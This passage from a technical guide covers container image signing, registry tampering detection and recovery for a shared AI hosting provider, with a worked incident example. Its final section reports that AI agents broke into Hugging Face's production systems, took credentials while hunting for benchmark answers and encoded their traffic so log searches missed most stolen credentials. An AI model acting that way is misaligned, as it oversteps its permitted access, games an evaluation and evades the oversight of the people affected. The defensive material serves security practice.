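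Someone has to monitor Sigstore's log. In interviews for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Sigstore users valued the log because it let them audit what their organisation had signed, but six of them said its constraints caused difficulties.

#### Flaws in the verifier

Cosign has had flaws of its own. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign/V3 package* (2026), Cosign would accept a bundle crafted with a genuine log entry that was unrelated to the image. An attacker with a stolen identity could have used this to keep a signature out of the log that the monitor watches. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw. Version 2.6.5 later fixed another verification bypass, which involved the older bundle format, according to NewReleases' *github sigstore/cosign v2.6.5*. The verifier therefore needs prompt updates. Updating the command-line tool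 may not be enough, because cluster rules often contain their own copy of Cosign's code.

### Old images with valid signatures

Suppose Harrow's Monday build had a serious security flaw, which Harrow fixed in Thursday's build, and the provider signed both builds. An attacker with push access can point `v1` back at Monday's image, whose signature is still genuine. Kalu and Davis list such replay and downgrade attacks among the dangers of central registries.

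Expiry dates rarely help to withdraw a bad image. Amazon's managed signatures are valid for 135 months by default, so Monday's image would pass the check until 2038. The operator can choose a shorter period, but then an unchanged service can't restart after its signature expires unless the provider signs the image again. Revoking the signature is a better way to withdraw a single bad build, and AWS's sample verifier also checks for revocation.

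Cosign's short-lived certificates don't make signatures expire either. The fourth condition defined by Fotiou and colleagues compares the time of the log entry with the certificate's validity period. Both are fixed at signing, so a signature that passes today will also pass in five years, although Fotiou and colleagues write that the condition prevents the replay of old signatures.

#### The Update Framework

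The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing software updates that addresses this problem. The publisher signs a list of what is current, in addition to the hashes of the files. It uses four kinds of signed file:

| File | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The current digest for each name | Shows which image `v1` should be |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Stops an attacker from combining old and new lists |
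| Timestamp | The current snapshot; expires soon, for example after a day | Shows that the lists are recent |
| Root | The keys that may sign the other files | Lets the publisher replace a stolen key |

Suppose version 57 of the targets file gives Monday's digest for `v1`, and version 58 gives Thursday's. An attacker who controls the registry can serve version 57 again, with its genuine signatures. A verifier that has already accepted version 58 will reject version 57 because its number is lower. A new verifier has no earlier version to compare against, but it will reject the old timestamp file once that file expires, so the attacker can deceive it for at most a day.

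The publisher can keep the root keys offline and require several people to sign any change to them. The key for the timestamp file has to be online, because a program uses it every day, but someone who steals only that key can't add a new image to the list.

Docker Content Trust was built on TUF and published a list of current images. Cosign and Notation sign individual digests without publishing such a list. Cosign uses TUF only to deliver the keys that verifiers need. A provider that replaces Docker Content Trust with either tool therefore loses some protection against old images and has to restore it another way.

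The example provider doesn't need a full TUF system for its own clusters. It already signs a build number with each image, and its control software records which build each customer is running, so the admission rule can refuse any older build unless someone has approved the rollback. TUF is more useful to a provider that distributes images to clusters it doesn't control, or that can't rely on its deployment record.

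### Model weights outside the image

An image signature, like a digest, doesn't cover model weights that a program downloads when it starts. On an AI service, those weights may be most of what a customer runs.

Harrow could put the weights in the image, which would add a very large layer, or sign them separately. Cosign can sign any file, and NVIDIA's catalogue of AI software, NGC, has had Sigstore-signed models since July 2025. The start program then verifies the weights before loading them. Because the program and the public key are inside the signed image, an attacker can't remove the check without changing the image. The signed statement for the weights should also name the customer, the model and the version, or an attacker could substitute another signed model.

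Signed models have been rare on public sites. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 2 million changes to models on Hugging Face in 2023, of which 1,240 had signatures. Hugging Face marked 296 of those as valid.

### How many people sign

The same study found that in 2023, publishers signed 1.0% of tags on Docker Hub and 0.2% of files on PyPI, the Python package registry, compared with 97.1% on Maven Central, the Java package registry. Maven Central is the only one of the four registries studied that requires signatures. Of the signatures there, 72.9% were good, and the rest failed mostly because their keys had expired or could not be found. The Docker Hub figure covers only Docker Content Trust, so it leaves out images signed with Cosign.

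Signing has grown where the build system does it automatically. In samples collected in 2026, Santos-Grueiro found that 43% of JavaScript packages on npm and 40% of packages on PyPI had at least one release with provenance signed using short-lived certificates. The samples favour frequently released packages, so the shares for all packages are probably lower.

No recent count of signed container images is available, so the figures here come from surveys. In Red Hat's *The state of cloud-native security* (2026), 49% of 600 IT professionals reported that their organisations use image signing and verification. In DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security* (2026), 12% of 222 professionals said they always sign images before production and 32% said they sometimes do. Together, 44% sign at least some images, which is close to Red Hat's figure. Both companies sell products for signing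 and verifying images, and neither survey measured how many clusters refuse unsigned images.

A provider of a shared service builds every customer's image itself, so unlike a public registry, it can sign all of them without asking customers to do anything. For outside images, it still has to expect that many are unsigned and rely on its own review.

### What a signature can't show about a customer's image

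The main argument against signing customers' images is that a signature proves where an image came from, but not that it is harmless. The provider will sign whatever Harrow uploads, including a program that contains a malicious package. It will also sign Tarn's hostile program, as long as Tarn runs it under its own name. Staff may trust an image too much because it has a valid signature. The provider also has to run a signing service and a verifier, and a failure in either can stop deployments.

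Even so, an attack through the registry depends on an image with a false origin. If Tarn pushes an image into Harrow's repository, the cluster only has to check whether it came from Harrow's build, not whether it is harmful. Unlike a scanner, which can miss new malicious code, a signature check doesn't depend on recognising the code.

The earlier cases show where this helps. The table assumes that the provider or publisher had signed its images in a protected pipeline and that the cluster required those signatures:

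| Access or attack | Would the check have stopped an altered image? |
|---|---|
| Write access to the registry at Alibaba and Hugging Face | Yes, unless the attacker could also obtain signatures |
| Registry keys at SAP | Yes for the keys alone; no for an attacker who used the administrator rights to switch off the check |
| Package store at IBM | No, the pipeline would have signed an image with the altered package in it |
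| Trivy `0.69.4` | No, the attackers used the project's own release pipeline |
| Trivy `0.69.5` and `0.69.6`, and the KICS images | Yes, the attackers pushed them directly to Docker Hub |

Signatures add less protection for a provider that already deploys customers' images from a well-protected record of digests than for one that still deploys by tag, because fixed digests already block most of the overwritten images that signatures would catch. A provider that uses digests can reasonably start by signing its platform images, which are few and affect every customer.

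## Detecting tampering and recovering from exposed write access

Suppose the provider discovers that a push credential has been exposed for the past month. Staff need to know whether anyone misused it and, if so, which containers are running altered code. They can find out only from records the provider was already keeping.

### Records to keep before an incident

The provider needs three records, because none of them is enough alone:

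- A registry log of every push, tag change and deletion, with the time, the identity and the digest.
- A build record like the deployment record described earlier, plus each customer's files and the digest of the base image, so that the provider can build the image again.
- A running list of the digest of every container on every node, with its start and stop times.

Major registries can produce the log, but an operator may have to turn it on. Google Cloud's *Observability in Artifact Registry* explains that Data Access logs are off by default because they can be large. According to Google Cloud's *Artifact Registry audit logging*, these logs record pushes and deletions made with Docker. The Admin Activity log records tag changes made through Google's own API, so an investigator has to search both.

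Azure's registry can log pushes, pulls, deletions and removed tags, as well as logins with the identity and IP address, according to Microsoft. Azure collects none of this until the operator creates a diagnostic setting. Amazon records registry activity by default, but AWS says an ongoing record requires a trail, which copies the events to storage.

Amazon's sample entry for a push contains the identity, time, repository, tag and new digest. It also contains the whole manifest, so an investigator can see which layers an image had even after someone deletes it. The entry doesn't include the tag's previous digest, so the investigator has to look for earlier pushes to the same tag to find out whether a push moved it. This requires sorting the entries by time, because the log files aren't in order. The sample entry for a pull by tag has no digest at all, so the investigator has to work out from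 the push history which image the registry served.

Kubernetes reports the image digest of each running container only until somebody deletes the workload, so the provider should save a copy of these digests every few minutes. Many teams have no such record. In a blog post on the KICS attack, Robert notes that they often can't say which digest a machine pulled, when, or from which cache.

For images that support several processor types, the build record should list the digest of the index and the digest of each processor's version, as Docker's warning about KICS does. Otherwise a genuine container may look unrecorded.

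The provider should store all three records in a separate account where no registry administrator can edit them, and should keep them for a long time. The Docker Hub flaw described earlier was two years old when Docker fixed it, and a provider with 90 days of logs could have checked only about an eighth of that period.

### Signals worth an alert

| Signal | What it may mean | Common innocent cause |
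|---|---|---|
| A push with no matching build | Somebody is using a push credential outside the build system | An engineer pushed an urgent fix by hand |
| An attempted push by an identity meant only to pull | Somebody is testing a stolen node credential | A script has the wrong settings |
| One identity touching many customers' repositories | Somebody is copying or altering images in bulk | A scanner or backup job |
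| Any use of a decoy repository | Somebody is exploring the registry | A clean-up job that should skip it |
| A change to tag locks, access rules or logging | Somebody is preparing an overwrite or hiding one | Planned maintenance |

Ready-made rules cover part of this list. Rulehound, a site that collects detection rules, includes one from Splunk that reports pushes to Amazon's registry by anyone outside a list of known users (Rulehound's *AWS ECR Container Upload Unknown User*). Another, from Panther, reports registry activity from unexpected accounts or regions (Rulehound's *AWS ECR Events*). Neither would detect an attacker who uses an expected identity from an expected place, as the attackers did with Trivy's credentials on Docker Hub.

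Checking each push against the build record catches that case, because the provider never recorded the digest of the attacker's image. Docker caught the KICS attack in a similar way and concluded that the defence was to combine signals: no matching release, an unfamiliar source and unusual timing. The build-record check can't catch an attacker who has taken over the push program.

The limit on how many repositories an identity may access should depend on its job. A build for Harrow needs only Harrow's repository and the base images, so a request for any other customer's repository should trigger an alert. A node might pull images for 20 customers in a day. The control software accesses repositories for all 400, so counting them is useless. The provider should instead compare the software's activity with the deployments that staff or customers requested. Counts should also cover a longer period,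 such as 30 days, because a patient attacker might copy only three customers' images a day.

A decoy repository looks valuable but has no legitimate use:

```
registry.example/customers/c-04be77a1/fraud-model
```

No build writes to a decoy repository and no workload pulls from it, so an alert is rarely false. The provider can also leave a decoy login in a build worker's Docker configuration file, the kind of file that researchers copied at Smithery. The login should have no rights, and the registry must recognise its name and log any attempt to use it. An untouched decoy is weak evidence that nobody has broken in, because an attacker who already knows which image to replace has no reason to explore.

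Amazon can send an event for each completed push in near real time, so these events are good triggers for alerts. However, AWS's *Amazon ECR events and EventBridge* describes delivery as best effort, so some events may never arrive. An hourly job should compare the full log with the build record and report anything the alerts missed. The operator can test the whole setup by pushing a harmless image from the test-a account without a build and timing how long the alert takes to reach a person.

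### The recovery order

Once there is good reason to think that somebody has stolen a push credential, the provider should work in this order:

1. Stop all pushes, tag changes and deletions. Otherwise the attacker can alter an image after staff have checked it.
2. Revoke every credential that can write, so that the attacker can't return when pushes resume.
3. Compare the digests of stored and running images with the build record, to find out which customers are affected.
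4. Restore or rebuild every image that doesn't match. Nodes need a clean image to pull before anybody clears their caches.
5. Clear the caches on nodes, build workers and pull-through registries. A node may otherwise start the altered image again from its own disk.
6. Restart the affected workloads, because a running container keeps the files it started with.
7. Tell customers what happened and which of their secrets they need to replace.

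Some of these steps are too urgent to do in order. Once staff know a container is running altered code, they should save a copy of it for the investigation and then stop it immediately. If customers' passwords may have leaked, the provider should warn those customers at once and send the details later.

#### Stopping pushes without stopping pulls

Customers' services still need to pull images during the freeze. In the standard registry protocol, pulls use the HTTP methods GET and HEAD, while uploads and deletions use POST, PATCH, PUT and DELETE. A provider that runs its own registry can put a proxy in front of it to block the upload and deletion methods. On a hosted registry, the provider needs a rule that denies every identity write access, whatever other permissions it has.

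The freeze should pause automatic clean-up jobs, which might delete an unaltered image that a customer needs or an altered one that investigators want. It should also prevent new copies of any workload that names its image by tag from starting until staff have checked the tag.

#### Revoking everything at once

Docker advises revoking all credentials together before issuing any replacements. If staff replace them one at a time, an attacker who still holds an old one may be able to use it to steal the new ones. Revocation should cover refresh tokens, administrator passwords and the keys that sign tokens, since an attacker with a signing key can make new tokens.

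Credential rotation that misses even a few credentials can let attackers back in, as happened when the Trivy attackers returned to Aqua Security. *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack* (McCarthy, 2026) attributes a malicious Checkmarx plug-in published in May to credentials that the company had never fully revoked after March.

The provider also has to close the attacker's way in before it issues new secrets. SAP had not fully done this when it replaced its secrets in 2024.

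Some secrets are hard to revoke because the whole service depends on them. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes a key that could unlock every customer's database in Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB. Microsoft blocked the first entry point within two days, in November 2025, but didn't finish the redesign that removed the key until July 2026. A provider with one push key for all its builds should practise replacing it before an emergency.

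#### Restoring, rebuilding and clearing caches

If an attacker has moved a tag, staff can often point it back at the original image's recorded digest without rebuilding anything.

If the provider has no recorded digest to return to, it should rebuild the image from the customer's saved files, on a fresh worker and without a cache. The rebuild provides a safe replacement, but it doesn't show whether somebody altered the old image, because timestamps alone can change the digest. The provider should make one exception to the freeze for these builds by issuing a new credential that only the push program holds.

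Pulling a clean image doesn't remove an altered one already in a cache, as Docker warned KICS users. The simplest way to clear a node is to replace it with a new machine, which also removes anything else an intruder left there. Build caches need clearing too, or the next build may put an altered layer back.

#### What to tell customers

A customer needs to know whether anyone could have read its images, whether altered code ran in its account, and during what period. Pull logs show whom to contact. Docker used its records to notify the users who had pulled the malicious KICS images. Quick notice matters because an altered image can steal credentials for other systems. McCarthy links one of the KICS images to the later hijacking of a command-line tool from Bitwarden, a password-manager company whose automated updates had pulled the image.

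### A worked example: 1,200 running containers

Suppose the provider with 400 customers hasn't finished the improvements in the earlier sections. Its build workers still share a push key, and some workloads still name their images by tag. At 09:10 on Tuesday, the provider gets an alert that somebody has used the shared key to pull from a decoy repository.

Staff freeze the registry, revoke the key and every other write credential, and search the log for pushes with no matching build. Two entries concern Harrow:

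```
time    identity           repository                    tag   digest
03:12   build-worker-key   customers/harrow/translator   v1    sha256:e5d2...
03:52   build-worker-key   customers/harrow/translator   v1    sha256:c071...
```

The digest `sha256:c071...` belongs to Harrow's genuine Thursday build. The attacker replaced the image for 40 minutes and then put the original back. Anyone who looks only at the registry on Tuesday morning will find `v1` pointing to the right image.

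The running list shows the damage. Demand for translations rose at 03:30, and the cluster started two more copies on new nodes, which pulled the altered image. Staff compare all 1,200 running containers with the build record:

| Result | Containers | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Digest recorded for this customer and application | 1,131 | Leave running |
| Digest not recorded: Harrow's two new copies | 2 | Stop; restart from `sha256:c071...` |
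| Digest recorded, but for a different customer | 4 | Stop; restart from the right customer's digest |
| Digest not recorded: an engineer's urgent fix | 3 | Rebuild through the normal pipeline |
| No record: customer images older than the build record | 44 | Rebuild from saved files |
| No record: tools from outside publishers | 12 | Compare with digests obtained from the publishers |
| No record and no explanation | 4 | Stop, save a copy and investigate |

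1,131 containers match, 9 don't, and 60 have no record. The four containers with another customer's digest belong to a customer called Linden but are running a program the provider built for Tarn. A script that only checked whether each digest appeared somewhere in the build record would have passed them, so the comparison has to include the customer and the application.

Most of the other oddities turn out to be harmless, though staff could not have assumed this at 09:10. The engineer confirms the urgent fix, and staff trace the four unexplained containers to a monitoring tool that a former colleague installed by hand.

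Staff also check the registry's 2,600 tags. Of these, 2,573 point to the digest recorded for them, 24 have no recorded digest and 3 point to the wrong image. Two of the three are the tags for Linden's application and the engineer's fix. The third belongs to a customer whose service runs only at the end of the month, so no container is using the altered image yet. This problem therefore appeared only in the log and the registry, while Harrow's appeared only in the log and the list of running containers.

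The 44 older containers use 31 different images. If the provider can run four builds at a time and each takes 12 minutes, the rebuilds take eight rounds, or 96 minutes. If the attacker had altered the common base image, all 400 customer images might have needed rebuilding, which would have taken 20 hours, so during an incident staff should check the 12 platform repositories before the customer repositories. In this case, all 12 match.

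The provider then clears the caches, restarts the affected workloads and writes to its customers. It tells Harrow that altered code could read its users' texts and its stored passwords from about 03:30 until staff stopped the two containers, and it sends Linden a similar message. It tells the other customers that someone could have read their images, because the stolen key could pull from all 400 customer repositories.

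### Hugging Face's image check in July 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials while looking for the answers to a benchmark test. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised nodes and began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation, Hugging Face had already done so.

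On 16 July, Hugging Face first reported that its container images were clean, and on 27 July it published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In a summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze adds that the published images and packages matched their expected digests. It also says that the intruder had gained write access to source code, but that a review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated workflows.

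The source code review makes the digest check more convincing, because an image built from altered code would still have matched its recorded digest.

The account also contains two warnings for other providers. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the intrusion, but nobody connected them at the time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The second warning is that a provider could leave most of the stolen credentials working if it revokes only those its first search finds. In this intrusion, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of them because the intruder had encoded its traffic, and investigators found the rest only after decoding it.

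#### What matching digests can prove

Because a digest reveals only changes made after somebody recorded it, a match leaves several questions open:

| Open question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Was the image clean when somebody recorded its digest? | A review of the source code, packages and build system |
| Did the intruder alter the list of expected digests? | A copy of the list that the intruder couldn't reach |
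| Did the registry serve an altered image earlier? | A complete log of pushes and tag changes |
| Is an altered image still running somewhere? | The running list |
| Did anyone copy private images? | A complete log of pulls |

Matching digests also don't show that the intruder lacked the means to change an image. Dubach makes this point about Hugging Face's findings, noting that someone could have had write access even though no unauthorised package went out.

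Hugging Face says it verified its own container images and published packages, but for Spaces, its customers' applications, it reports only that it found no evidence of tampering. A customer can't tell from this whether anyone compared the image behind a particular Space with a build record. No outside investigator has publicly confirmed Hugging Face's findings, according to noze.

A provider's statement that it found no evidence of tampering means little unless it also says where it looked. In the Cosmos DB case, Microsoft said it had reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* points out that neither Microsoft nor Wiz has said what period the review covered. A provider reporting on its registry should give the dates its logs cover, the number of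 stored and running images it compared, and how many of those images had no record.
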